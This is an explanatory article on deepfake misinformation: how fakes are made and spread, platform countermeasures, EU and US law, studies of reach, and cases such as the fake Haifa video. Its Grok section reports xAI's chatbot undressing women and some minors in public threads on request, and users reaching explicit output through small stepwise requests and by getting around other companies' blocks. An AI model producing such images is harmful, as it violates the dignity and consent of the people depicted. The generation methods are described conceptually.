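# Deepfake-driven misinformation on social media: how it spreads and what platform interventions achieve

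## Deepfakes, misinformation and the route from photo to feed

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. The two only partly overlap, since a deepfake that makes an actor look younger in a film trailer misleads hardly anyone, and most misinformation involves no AI. Deepfakes that do misinform usually reach their audience through social media. Platform companies have tried many measures against them, including automatic scanning of uploads, warning labels, corrections by users, deletion and bans.

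### Two senses of the word

The word "deepfake" comes from a late 2017 post on Reddit. It then referred only to face swaps made with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, as Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) note in *AMMeBa*, a large survey of fact-checked misinformation. From that grew the narrow sense still in use, which is media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The broad sense covers any realistic AI-generated media, including images of a flood that never happened. Dufour and colleagues apply the word to everything generative AI produces except text.

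European law defines deepfakes relatively broadly. The EU's AI Act covers AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the resulting duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission interprets "existing" loosely to include things that could plausibly exist. A flattering AI picture of a product on its packaging can therefore count as a deepfake, while a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The definition does not require the maker to intend any deception.

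The numbers depend heavily on which definition a researcher uses, and many studies count every AI-generated image. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, use "deepfakes" and "AI-generated media" as synonyms. They ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and it flagged 5.9% of them. Just under half of the flagged images were benign or non-political, and many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits or overlays. The study does not report separately how many images show a real politician doing something that never happened.

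Two other studies of X are equally broad. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Politics*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify AI-generated political images. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, used a language model to identify which of 82,076 misleading posts contained AI-generated material, based on corrections written by users. Both methods are reasonable for counting synthetic media, but neither counts deepfakes in the narrow sense. The meaning of a figure for "deepfakes" depends on what the researchers set their detector to find, so it is worth checking.

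### Edited and miscaptioned media

People faked photographs long before AI. Soviet retouchers airbrushed Nikolai Yezhov out of a 1937 picture with Stalin after he fell from favour, and in 1994 *Time* magazine darkened O.J. Simpson's police photograph for its cover. Both are edited images, meaning real photographs changed by hand or with ordinary software. A miscaptioned image needs no editing, because the false part is the claim about what it shows.

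Deciding when an edited photo counts as a deepfake has become harder now that ordinary editing software contains AI. The European Commission considers whether the change affects how a viewer judges the picture. Correcting colour or removing a passer-by will usually not make a photo a deepfake, but heavy AI editing of the background in a news photograph may.

Miscaptioned pictures were the most common kind of image manipulation in the fact-checks that Dufour and colleagues studied, which run to November 2023. In newer data, AI is catching up with some older methods. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, used a vision-language model to sort 26,979 image posts from X, each with a user's note attached, by how the picture misleads. They checked a sample and accepted about four in five of the model's labels. The largest group, with over 7,000 posts, used pictures to give a slanted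 account, for instance by exaggerating what they showed. Pictures in the wrong context were also common. AI-generated images appeared about as often as forgeries such as fake documents.

Fact-checkers in Europe see a similar mixture. In June 2026, 15% of the fact-checks that members of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) network published in the EU and Norway were about AI-made or AI-altered content, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). That month's five most widespread false stories in Europe included AI videos that sexualised women at football matches and out-of-context footage of supposed protests in Albania. Software that looks for traces of AI might catch the football videos, but it would miss genuine footage with a false caption.

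### Feeds, reposts and re-uploads

A feed is the stream of posts that a user sees on opening the app. On most large platforms a ranking program puts it together afresh for each user. The program first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts have shared, and posts from strangers that similar users liked. It then estimates how likely this user is to react to each candidate, and adds the estimates up with weights that the company has chosen. In simplified form:

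score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Posts with high scores appear first. The score doesn't include accuracy unless the company adds a term for it, so a false post that provokes many comments can rank above a true one that provokes few. Platforms downrank a suspect post by lowering its score, so fewer people see it.

Users spread a post by reposting it or re-uploading it. The two look alike on screen, but stopping them takes different methods. A repost uses the platform's share button and links to the original, so when the platform labels or deletes the original, every repost changes with it. A re-upload is a saved copy posted as a new file, with its own view count and comments and no link to the first post. To find it, the platform has to recognise the picture itself, which someone may have cropped or written over.

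### The route in six stages

Ruth Haldane, an invented councillor, chairs the planning committee of a mid-sized town. A fake picture of her would travel roughly like this.

1. **A photo is public.** The council's website carries her portrait, and she has posted pictures of herself at a school fair. Voters expect to be able to see her, so hiding the photos is hardly an option.
2. **Someone copies it.** A resident who is angry about a housing scheme saves the school-fair picture to his phone. People save pictures all day for harmless reasons, and nothing about this one looks different to the platform.
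3. **AI alters it.** He gives the picture to an image generator and asks for the same woman taking an envelope of banknotes from a builder. The work happens on an AI company's servers or on his own computer, out of the platform's sight unless the platform also owns the tool.
4. **He posts the fake.** On Tuesday evening he puts it in the town's community group with the caption "Ask her who paid for the new estate." This is the first moment at which the platform has the file.
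5. **The feed and other users spread it.** Forty neighbours comment within an hour. Several say that it looks false, but the ranking program may count their comments as interest all the same. A regional account with 30,000 followers reposts the picture.
6. **Others re-upload copies elsewhere.** By Wednesday somebody has cropped out the group's name and posted the picture on a second platform, and somebody else has dropped it into a messaging group. If the first platform deletes the original on Thursday, these copies stay up.

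*FakeTagger* (Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) contains an early version of this route, which ends at stage 4 with the upload of the altered face. Not every fake passes through all six stages. A fully synthetic flood scene needs no victim's photo and enters at stage 3. If the resident had posted the real school-fair picture and written that the man beside Haldane was bribing her, he would have skipped stage 3, and no test for AI would have helped her.

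### Where the countermeasures act

*A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (Karami, 2025) groups platform measures by purpose. Removing content is meant to coerce, reducing its reach is meant to restrict, and adding information such as a warning label is meant to persuade. Platforms also combine these measures. In 2020, Twitter put warnings on some misleading election posts and also stopped users from liking them, or from retweeting them without adding a comment. Grouping measures by the stage at which they act is more useful than grouping them by purpose when tracing how a fake spreads.

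| Measure | How it works | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| File matching | Software compares a short fingerprint of each upload (a perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes the image) with fingerprints of known fakes | 4 and 6 |
| Classifiers | A trained model scores how likely a file is to be AI-generated | 4 and 6 |
| Marks in the file | A watermark (a hidden signal in the pixels or sound) or a provenance record (signed data on how the file came about) travels with the file | Added at 1 or 3, read at 4 and 6 |
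| Labels | The platform shows a notice that a post contains AI-generated or altered media | 5 |
| Notes | Users or fact-checkers write a correction that appears with the post | 5 |
| Downranking | The platform places the post lower in feeds and search results | 5 |
| Removal | The platform deletes the post | 5, and 6 where it also finds the copies |
| Account sanctions | The poster gets a strike, loses reach or income, or loses the account | 4, for the poster's next fake |

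Nothing in the table acts at stage 2, and only the makers of AI tools can act at stage 3. The measures also depend on one another. File matching, classifiers and marks in the file can find a fake, but they do not by themselves change what anyone sees. Labels, downranking, removal and account sanctions do, but only after a machine or a person has picked out the post. If a platform's classifier misses Haldane's picture and nobody reports it, the platform will not label it. Community notes are a partial exception, because the users who write them also find the posts.

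### Coverage, delay and effect

Three quantities describe how well any of these measures works. Coverage is the share of relevant deepfakes that the measure reaches. Delay is the time between the first posting and when the measure starts working. Effect is the change it then produces in belief, sharing or views. Karami cites a similar idea from criminology, that punishment deters when it is sufficiently certain, swift and severe.

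The three belong together because, to a first approximation, they multiply:

share of harm prevented = coverage × share of views still to come × effect

Delay reduces the middle term, the share of views still to come when the platform acts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform labels 40% of political deepfakes, that the label arrives after 70% of the views, and that people who see it are 30% less likely to believe the picture. The label then prevents 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 of the false beliefs, or under 4%. If it appeared at the moment of posting, it would prevent 12%. An experiment that showed volunteers a labelled post and reported the 30% would be correct, but it would be a poor guide to what the label does for Haldane. Removal has a far larger effect on the remaining views because the post is gone, but removing one fake in ten after 80% of the views would prevent only 2% of the false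 beliefs.

The formula is rough. It treats all fakes as equally popular, so it underestimates the effect of a measure that reaches the most-viewed ones first. It also ignores displacement, the move of banned activity to another site or account, and leaves out genuine posts that a platform labels or deletes by mistake. Researchers also measure effect in different units. Survey experiments usually record belief, while platforms' own logs record views or shares, and a 30% fall in belief is not equivalent to a 30% fall in views or shares.

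### Political deception and intimate deepfakes

Suppose the resident had used the school-fair picture to make a nude image of Haldane instead. An intimate deepfake is a sexual or nude deepfake of a real person made without their consent, and it harms that person even if every viewer knows it is fake. A label can fully counter the bribery picture by persuading people not to believe it, but the same label would be nearly useless on the nude image, even though it would be accurate. Interventions against political deception should therefore be judged mostly by their effect on belief and sharing, and those against intimate deepfakes by whether people can still see the image.

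The law takes a similar approach. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent. Its duties for platforms began a year later, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces those duties, has opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests (FTC, 2026). The Act does not help Haldane, because the bribery picture is not intimate.

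For political fakes, the EU's AI Act relies on disclosure. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must label it, though evident satire needs only a lighter form of label. The guidelines exempt private individuals, even when they spread their deepfakes on social media. A consultancy that made the bribery picture for a rival's campaign would therefore have to label it, but the angry resident, acting for himself, would not. The Act doesn't require platforms that merely carry the picture to label it either. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the very largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate. It lists prominent markings on deceptive media as one way to do so, whatever tool produced the fake. For intimate deepfakes, the European Commission states that a label does not make unlawful images lawful.

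American law also gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to take down an intimate image and any known identical copies, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). This limit doesn't count the time between the first posting and the request. If the image went up on Tuesday and Haldane learns of it on Friday, three days have passed before the 48 hours can begin.

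## Turning a victim's photo into a fake

The angry resident can turn Ruth Haldane's school-fair photo into a fake in several ways, which differ in the material they require and in how much of the photo the fake keeps. The amount kept matters to platforms because software that looks for copies of a known picture can recognize a fake only by the parts it shares with that picture.

### How the methods work

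Wang and colleagues divide face fakes into identity swaps, face reenactment, attribute editing and entire synthesis. They were writing about generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images, a second classifies images as real or fake, and training them against each other improves both. Many newer generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures until they can turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a description or an example.

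A face swap puts the victim's face on somebody else's body. In a common design, one network reduces each frame of an actor's performance to a compact code for pose, expression and lighting. A second network, trained on the victim's face, draws that face from the code. Reenactment, or expression transfer, starts with the victim's own picture or footage. The program redraws the face to copy another person's mouth and head movements, so that Haldane appears to speak an actor's lines.

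Attribute editing changes one feature of a picture, such as hair or clothing, and leaves the rest. The bribery picture could be made in much the same way, if the generator keeps Haldane and changes her surroundings. A nude could also be made this way, by keeping the victim's face and inventing the body. *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes software that analyses the contours of a clothed person's body and replaces it with an artificial naked one.

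Video generators can also animate a still photo. They learn from large numbers of clips how scenes tend to continue, then predict the frames that would follow the photo and make up any details it does not show. To clone a voice, a network condenses a recording into a description of how the person sounds, and a speech synthesiser uses that description to read out any text in their voice.

The last method teaches an image generator one particular face. A general model may be able to draw a film star from memory but not a councillor from a mid-sized town, so the maker trains it further on photos of her, which is called fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheap. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. The training leaves such a table, W, as it is and learns a small correction to it:

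W′ = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 10 columns, and A has 10 rows and 1,000 columns, together they hold only 20,000, or 2% as many. The correction, stored as B and A, therefore fits in a small file that other people can download and add to the same model. They can then produce new pictures of the person from a written description.

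| Method | Input | What survives of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Pictures of the victim's face, and someone else's photo or video | The likeness of the face; body and background come from the other file |
| Expression transfer | A photo or video of the victim, and a performance to copy | Usually the clothing and background; the moving parts of the face are new |
| Attribute editing | One photo | Most of what lies outside the edited area |
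| Animated still | One photo | An opening frame close to the photo; later frames drift away from it |
| Voice clone | A recording of the victim speaking | The sound of the voice, but no passage of the recording |
| Fine-tuned model | A set of photos | The likeness, but no single photo |

A fingerprint of the school-fair photo may therefore match a lightly edited copy. It will not match a face swap onto another body or a picture generated by a fine-tuned model, although software that compares faces might find both. Wang and colleagues designed a hidden mark to survive the manipulation, but the mark helps only if someone added it to the photo beforehand.

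### Falling cost and skill

The first face swaps of 2017 took some technical skill and a large collection of pictures of the victim. By 2021, there were free apps that required no expertise, according to Wang and colleagues. In 2026, making a nude fake takes only one ordinary portrait and an email address, and the first few images are free, as Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a German guide to the new EU rules. Shultz, who researches sexual deepfakes, says the result arrives within seconds.

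*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a test of ten nudify websites. To avoid harming a real person, the testers uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture. No site rejected the picture for its content. Eight started undressing the figure without payment, and six delivered a nude for free. Many such sites can also turn a photo into an explicit video, with a menu of acts and poses.

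### Civitai's market for custom fakes

People who cannot fine-tune a model of a particular person themselves can pay someone else to do it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied this trade on Civitai, a site where about three million registered users share image generators and what they make with them. Users can post a "bounty", a request with a reward attached, and others compete to fulfil it. The researchers collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025.

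Most of them, 2,984, asked for a LoRA, a tool that can produce any number of pictures and that other people can reuse. Across all bounties, not only those for deepfakes, the average reward was $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest, excluding any extra payments that users arranged in the comments.

Of the 4,847 requests, 323 asked for deepfakes of real people, 299 of them non-sexual and 24 sexual. The sexual count is probably too low because OpenAI's models refused to process the most explicit example images, so the researchers searched adult requests by title and description alone. The buyer of a LoRA can also use it for sexual purposes later, even if the request looked harmless.

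The busiest 20% of requesters posted about 56% of the deepfake requests, compared with 49% of adult requests in general. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone posts equally often and 1 when one user posts everything, was 0.45 for deepfakes and 0.37 for adult requests. This is only moderate concentration. If Civitai had banned the busiest fifth, about 44% of the deepfake requests would still have been posted.

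As a countermeasure, Civitai showed a notice on some bounties that only work-safe, non-commercial images of real people were allowed, with a way for the person depicted to request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-sexual deepfake requests but only 58.3% of the sexual ones. The second figure is 14 of 24 requests, so a few cases would change it a lot. Those 14 pages displayed a rule against sexual images alongside a request for them. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how soon the notice appeared or whether it deterred anyone.

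In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for depictions of real people, but the researchers kept finding them. Civitai extended the stricter policy to the whole site in May 2025, after the researchers had finished collecting data.

### Who the victims are

Women make up most of the victims in every count. On Civitai, 289 of the 323 deepfake requests targeted women, most often actresses. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models of real people on the site, 96% of which depicted women. Together, the models had been downloaded almost 15 million times.

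Politicians are affected too. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" it, including 46 women, or roughly one in six women members. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time. For 22 members, the researchers found pages that put a link to a nudify app next to the politician's portrait or biography. Many other hits were search records whose content was gone or may never have existed. The one-in-six figure therefore better reflects how widely this trade uses politicians' names than how many of them appear in fakes.

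A search by name will miss private victims. Data from X give a better idea of what share of victims are private, because the requests on X were public.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns X. Users can address it in public threads, and in December 2025 xAI let it edit images. A user could reply to a woman's photo with an instruction to undress her, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, note that making and sharing an intimate deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining the victim's picture, generating the fake in private and posting it. On X, a user could do all four with a single reply. xAI controlled both the feed and the generator, so it could have stopped a fake before it was generated.

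Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. For comparison, the forum Mr. Deepfakes, now closed, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak.

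The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used a random sample of 20,000 images to produce a higher estimate: 65%, or about three million, were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children. Its definition was broader, covering men and children as well as anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of about 20,000 images, and 81% of those people were women. This means roughly 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the *Times* estimate.

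None of these counts shows how many of the people had consented, but a smaller sample suggests that few had. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Some were replies to women's self-portraits.

On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's X account to paying users. This reduced the volume, but, as Futurism noted, those users could still undress people in photos. X then restricted the editing itself, on 14 January according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and said that the account would no longer make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The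 limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined the roughly 50,000 in which it had produced an image. They used a vision-language model to identify conversations in which Grok had fulfilled a request for an intimate image of a real person, and human annotators checked the results. About 3% of the image conversations, some 1,500, included such a request. Users often worked in small steps, asking for a more revealing outfit, a different pose or a more transparent fabric. About 81% of the people targeted looked like women, and 23% were private individuals.

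The 41% and 3% figures are not directly comparable, because the *Times* counted sexualised images of women, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which a user explicitly asked for such an image of a real person and got it. Fontana and colleagues also could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those because they were intimate. The limits very likely contributed to the fall, though some users may just have lost interest. X was clearly slow to act. The first restriction came eight days after Musk's post and the second after two weeks, when millions of images were already public.

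Conger and colleagues reported that governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations. TechSpot also lists France, Australia and Brazil. Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. X said it removed illegal content and permanently suspended accounts, and that people who prompted Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. That policy penalises the user, although X's own chatbot made and posted the picture.

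### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the AI Act did not include a ban on nudification tools. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is meant to act at stage 3 of the route, before any platform has the file.

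The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not offer a system made to produce either kind of material. It must also have reasonable and adequate safeguards on a general image generator or chatbot if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nudes of real people, though users can get around the blocks.

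Much of what Grok produced in January would fall outside this definition. The regulation exempts realistic pictures of partly nude people if they show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity, so it doesn't cover putting a woman in an ordinary bikini. It doesn't cover the bribery picture of Haldane either. If the resident made a nude of her, the ban would apply to the company behind the tool but probably not to him, again because he is acting for himself. He could still face criminal charges under national law.

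Consent is hard to check. Under the regulation, providers of tools made for intimate images should collect consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it. The nudify sites that Mantzarlis examined mostly used checkboxes and pop-up warnings. On Civitai, a few requesters said the person in their bounty was themselves or their spouse, which is just as hard to verify.

National authorities enforce the ban, and the Commission's AI Office coordinates them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop these tools from spreading. The tools may be easier to keep out of app stores than out of search results. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no dedicated nudify apps in Apple's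 and Google's stores, but a Google search returned lists of nudify websites.

On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which was under Estonian law, seemed to have been taken down. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but later traffic can be compared with October's, when the ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU and more than 38 million worldwide. Mantzarlis also found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, so regulators can approach those companies even when a site's operator is anonymous or abroad.

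Open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, are harder to control. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, warned lawmakers against making the original developers liable for every misuse by others, because that could stifle open research and strengthen the largest companies. Köver explains that under the new rules, someone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the altered version. To enforce this, an authority has to find out who altered the model, and copies already downloaded will keep working.

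## How deepfakes reach an audience

Most deepfakes on social media reach few people, but a handful reach hundreds of thousands or millions. Three studies have measured their reach, and the results appear to disagree. In a sample of images from Canada's 2025 election, deepfakes made up a much smaller share of views than of images. Two studies of misleading posts on X found that AI-generated ones spread more widely than the rest.

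### Canada's 2025 election

Livernoche and colleagues collected image posts about the election from 24 to 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. Their detector flagged 7.9% of the images on X as fake, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky, and 5.9% overall. The true shares are probably a little higher, because the detector misses about a fifth of fakes. The Reddit figure is uncertain because it comes from only 48 flagged images.

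Six months later, the researchers checked the view counts of the posts on X. The flagged posts made up 7.9% of the posts in the sample but drew 0.5% of the views, so a deepfake got roughly a sixteenth of the average audience. The researchers also had a vision-language model sort the flagged images by their apparent message. The politically harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views, and images that attacked a person or a group did especially badly.

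Realistic pictures that imitate news photographs ("fabricated" images) were fairly rare, but they drew more views than most other kinds of political deepfake. The picture of Ruth Haldane taking a bribe would belong to this group. The comparison is with other deepfakes, so the study does not show that fabricated images drew more views than real photographs.

The low view counts have at least two possible explanations. Users may have scrolled past the deepfakes, or they may never have seen them, because the accounts that posted the most deepfakes had few followers. Accounts with large followings seldom posted any. The researchers did not adjust the view counts for follower numbers, so they cannot separate the two explanations. Deletion is an unlikely cause, because similar shares of the deepfake posts (13.8%) and the other posts (13.0%) were gone after six months.

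The sample also lacks videos, retweets and posts from accounts with fewer than 100 followers. It counts posts rather than distinct pictures, so if fifty people re-uploaded the same fake, it would appear as fifty posts, each with a modest audience.

### AI posts compared with other misinformation

The other two studies use community notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. X shows a note under a post only when raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and her co-authors analyzed 82,076 misleading posts with such notes, from January 2023 to January 2025. According to the notes, 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3%, contained AI-generated material. On average, these posts received 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts.

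Some of this difference has little to do with AI. The AI posts contained pictures or videos more often, for instance, and 19% of them were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers therefore used a regression, which estimates how AI and other features of a post are each related to its success. In simplified form:

log(expected reposts) = b₀ + b₁ × AI + terms for topic, tone, media type, followers and so on

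The variable AI is 1 for an AI-generated post and 0 for any other. The researchers estimated b₁ at 0.148. Since e^0.148 is about 1.16, an AI post received about 16% more reposts than an otherwise similar post. By the same method, it received 12% more views and 19% more likes. The difference in views shrank by more than two-thirds, while the difference in reposts hardly changed.

The remaining advantage may have other causes. The regression does not control for how surprising or funny a picture is, and people may use AI to make the sort of picture that would spread anyway. Many of the popular posts may also have fooled nobody. A language model rated 77% of the AI posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others. The researchers had told the model that all the posts were misleading, which probably made its ratings harsher for both groups.

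*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) introduces a larger collection called CONVEX. It matches 66,135 notes about images and 86,131 notes about videos with the posts they criticise, and covers January 2021 to January 2026. Unlike Drolsbach's sample, it includes notes that never got enough support to be shown publicly. The researchers used keywords and a vision-language model to sort the posts into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned media.

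They added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and called it viral if the total was in the top 1% for its month and medium. They then calculated a "virality share" for each category:

virality share = category's share of viral posts ÷ category's share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a category goes viral as often as expected for its size. The monthly values averaged 1.56 for AI images and 1.25 for AI videos.

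| Category | Share of image entries | Virality share, images | Share of video entries | Virality share, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |

Suppose that CONVEX had 2,000 image entries in some month. The top 1%, or 20 images, would count as viral. If 16.3% of the 2,000 were AI-generated, a proportional share of the 20 would be about three. With a virality share of 1.56, there would be about five. An AI image therefore had a 1.56% chance of going viral, compared with 1% for images overall. The monthly values vary widely because so few posts are in the top 1%, but AI images and videos were above 1 in most months.

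Miscaptioned media still made up most of the viral posts because there was so much of it. A platform that dealt perfectly with AI fakes would leave most of the viral visual misinformation in CONVEX untouched.

In CONVEX, "viral" mostly means well liked. Likes usually far outnumber reposts, as in Drolsbach's data, where posts collected 823 million likes and 115 million reposts. Chrysidis and colleagues found that people tended to like AI posts, while miscaptioned posts drew relatively more replies and reposts. Drolsbach's unadjusted figures are similar, with AI posts having a much larger advantage in likes than in reposts. A like can raise a post's ranking, but a repost passes it directly to another user's followers.

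CONVEX also leaves out posts that had disappeared before the researchers collected the data, so the worst AI fakes are missing if X had already deleted them or suspended the accounts behind them. Posts are counted twice if two users wrote notes on them.

### Why the results differ

The three studies can all be right because they compare different things. The Canadian study compares AI images with all election images, including ordinary photographs from politicians and news outlets. The studies of community notes compare AI misinformation with other misinformation, and include only posts that somebody noticed. Images that very few people see rarely get a note, let alone a helpful one.

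As a hypothetical example, suppose users post 1,000 AI images. Ten of them get 200,000 views each and attract notes, while the other 990 get 100 views each. The AI images then average about 2,100 views, far fewer than genuine photographs if those average 30,000. But if other misleading posts with notes average 150,000 views, the ten AI images with notes each get a third more views than that.

So AI did not guarantee an audience in Canada, and on X, among misleading posts that already had an audience, the AI-generated ones had a moderate advantage. We can learn little from either result about the most convincing fakes. If a fake fools everyone, no user writes a note saying that it is AI-generated, so it will be missing from both Drolsbach's and CONVEX's AI groups. None of the three studies would have included local fakes such as Haldane's picture, which was posted in a town's community group.

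### Who posts them

In Canada, much of the posting came from accounts that posted often but had few followers. Several of the most active mainly posted defamatory or conspiratorial images, while people who posted only a few deepfakes mostly shared harmless ones.

The detector flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts as deepfakes, against 3.9% from left-leaning accounts. Part of this gap comes from the choice of platform, since more than half of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where deepfakes were rare. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%. The researchers used a language model to guess each user's leaning from five recent posts, so they could not classify many of the accounts.

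Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, found that a small share of accounts also posted most of the AI-generated images before the 2024 US election. About 12% of the images in their sample, from July to September 2024, were AI-generated, and 10% of image spreaders accounted for 80% of those. The researchers used the h-index to find the most influential accounts. An account has an h-index of 5 if at least five of its AI posts got five or more retweets each, but fewer than six got six or more, so one widely shared post is not enough for a high score.

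The accounts with high scores were more likely than others to lean right, to subscribe to X Premium and to behave like automated accounts.

Drolsbach's sample looks less concentrated. Accounts that shared AI posts with a helpful note had only 1.44 such posts each on average, compared with 2.43 for accounts that shared other misleading posts. The accounts with AI posts averaged 596,000 followers, fewer than the 882,000 of the other accounts but far more than an ordinary user has. A few huge accounts pull up such averages, and people who write notes are also more likely to see posts by well-known accounts.

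Together, the studies suggest that small accounts that post frequently are responsible for a large share of the deepfakes, while the few posts that go viral get most of the views. Suspending the busiest posters would probably reduce the number of deepfakes more than it would reduce their audience. To reduce the audience, a platform also has to catch the occasional deepfake that goes viral, which may come from an account with no record of posting them.

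### The fake Haifa video

A fake video of the Israeli city of Haifa in ruins spread widely during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what may stay on Facebook and its other platforms, later examined the case in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the source for this account.

The footage seems to have started on TikTok, where the news agency AFP identified a very similar video as false and AI-generated. On 15 June, two days into the war, a copy appeared on a Facebook page with 161,000 followers. The page claimed to be a news source, but the user who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video showed wrecked buildings, rubble and smoke under the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The caption combined headline phrases about missiles, world leaders and wildfires with unrelated hashtags,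 presumably to attract more viewers.

The video received more than 700,000 views, over four times the page's number of followers. Some people may have watched it more than once, but it very likely spread well beyond those followers.

Meta had several chances to catch the video. On the day it was posted, one of Meta's classifiers put it in a queue for outside fact-checkers, who never rated it because Meta sends them more suspect posts than they can check. Six users reported the video nine times in total, but Meta's automated systems ranked the reports too low for an employee to review them. Several commenters wrote that the video was AI-generated, and it had visible signs of this, including unrealistic white birds flying through the scene.

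One of the six users eventually appealed to the Oversight Board, complaining about "terrorism acts" on Facebook and giving no clear sign of knowing that the video was fake. After the Board took the case, Meta decided that the post could stay because it did not contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm, and that it was too late for a label to be useful. The Board agreed that the post could stay but ruled that Meta should have labelled it.

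The video instead disappeared because Meta disabled three administrators' accounts, which also removed the page and its posts. Meta had investigated after the Board asked who was behind the page. One account had misrepresented its owner's identity, another belonged to the owner of a disabled account, and the third had used forbidden methods to increase engagement. Until its removal, the page had been eligible for Stars, a programme through which viewers pay creators. The Board did not say in its decision whether the page earned anything.

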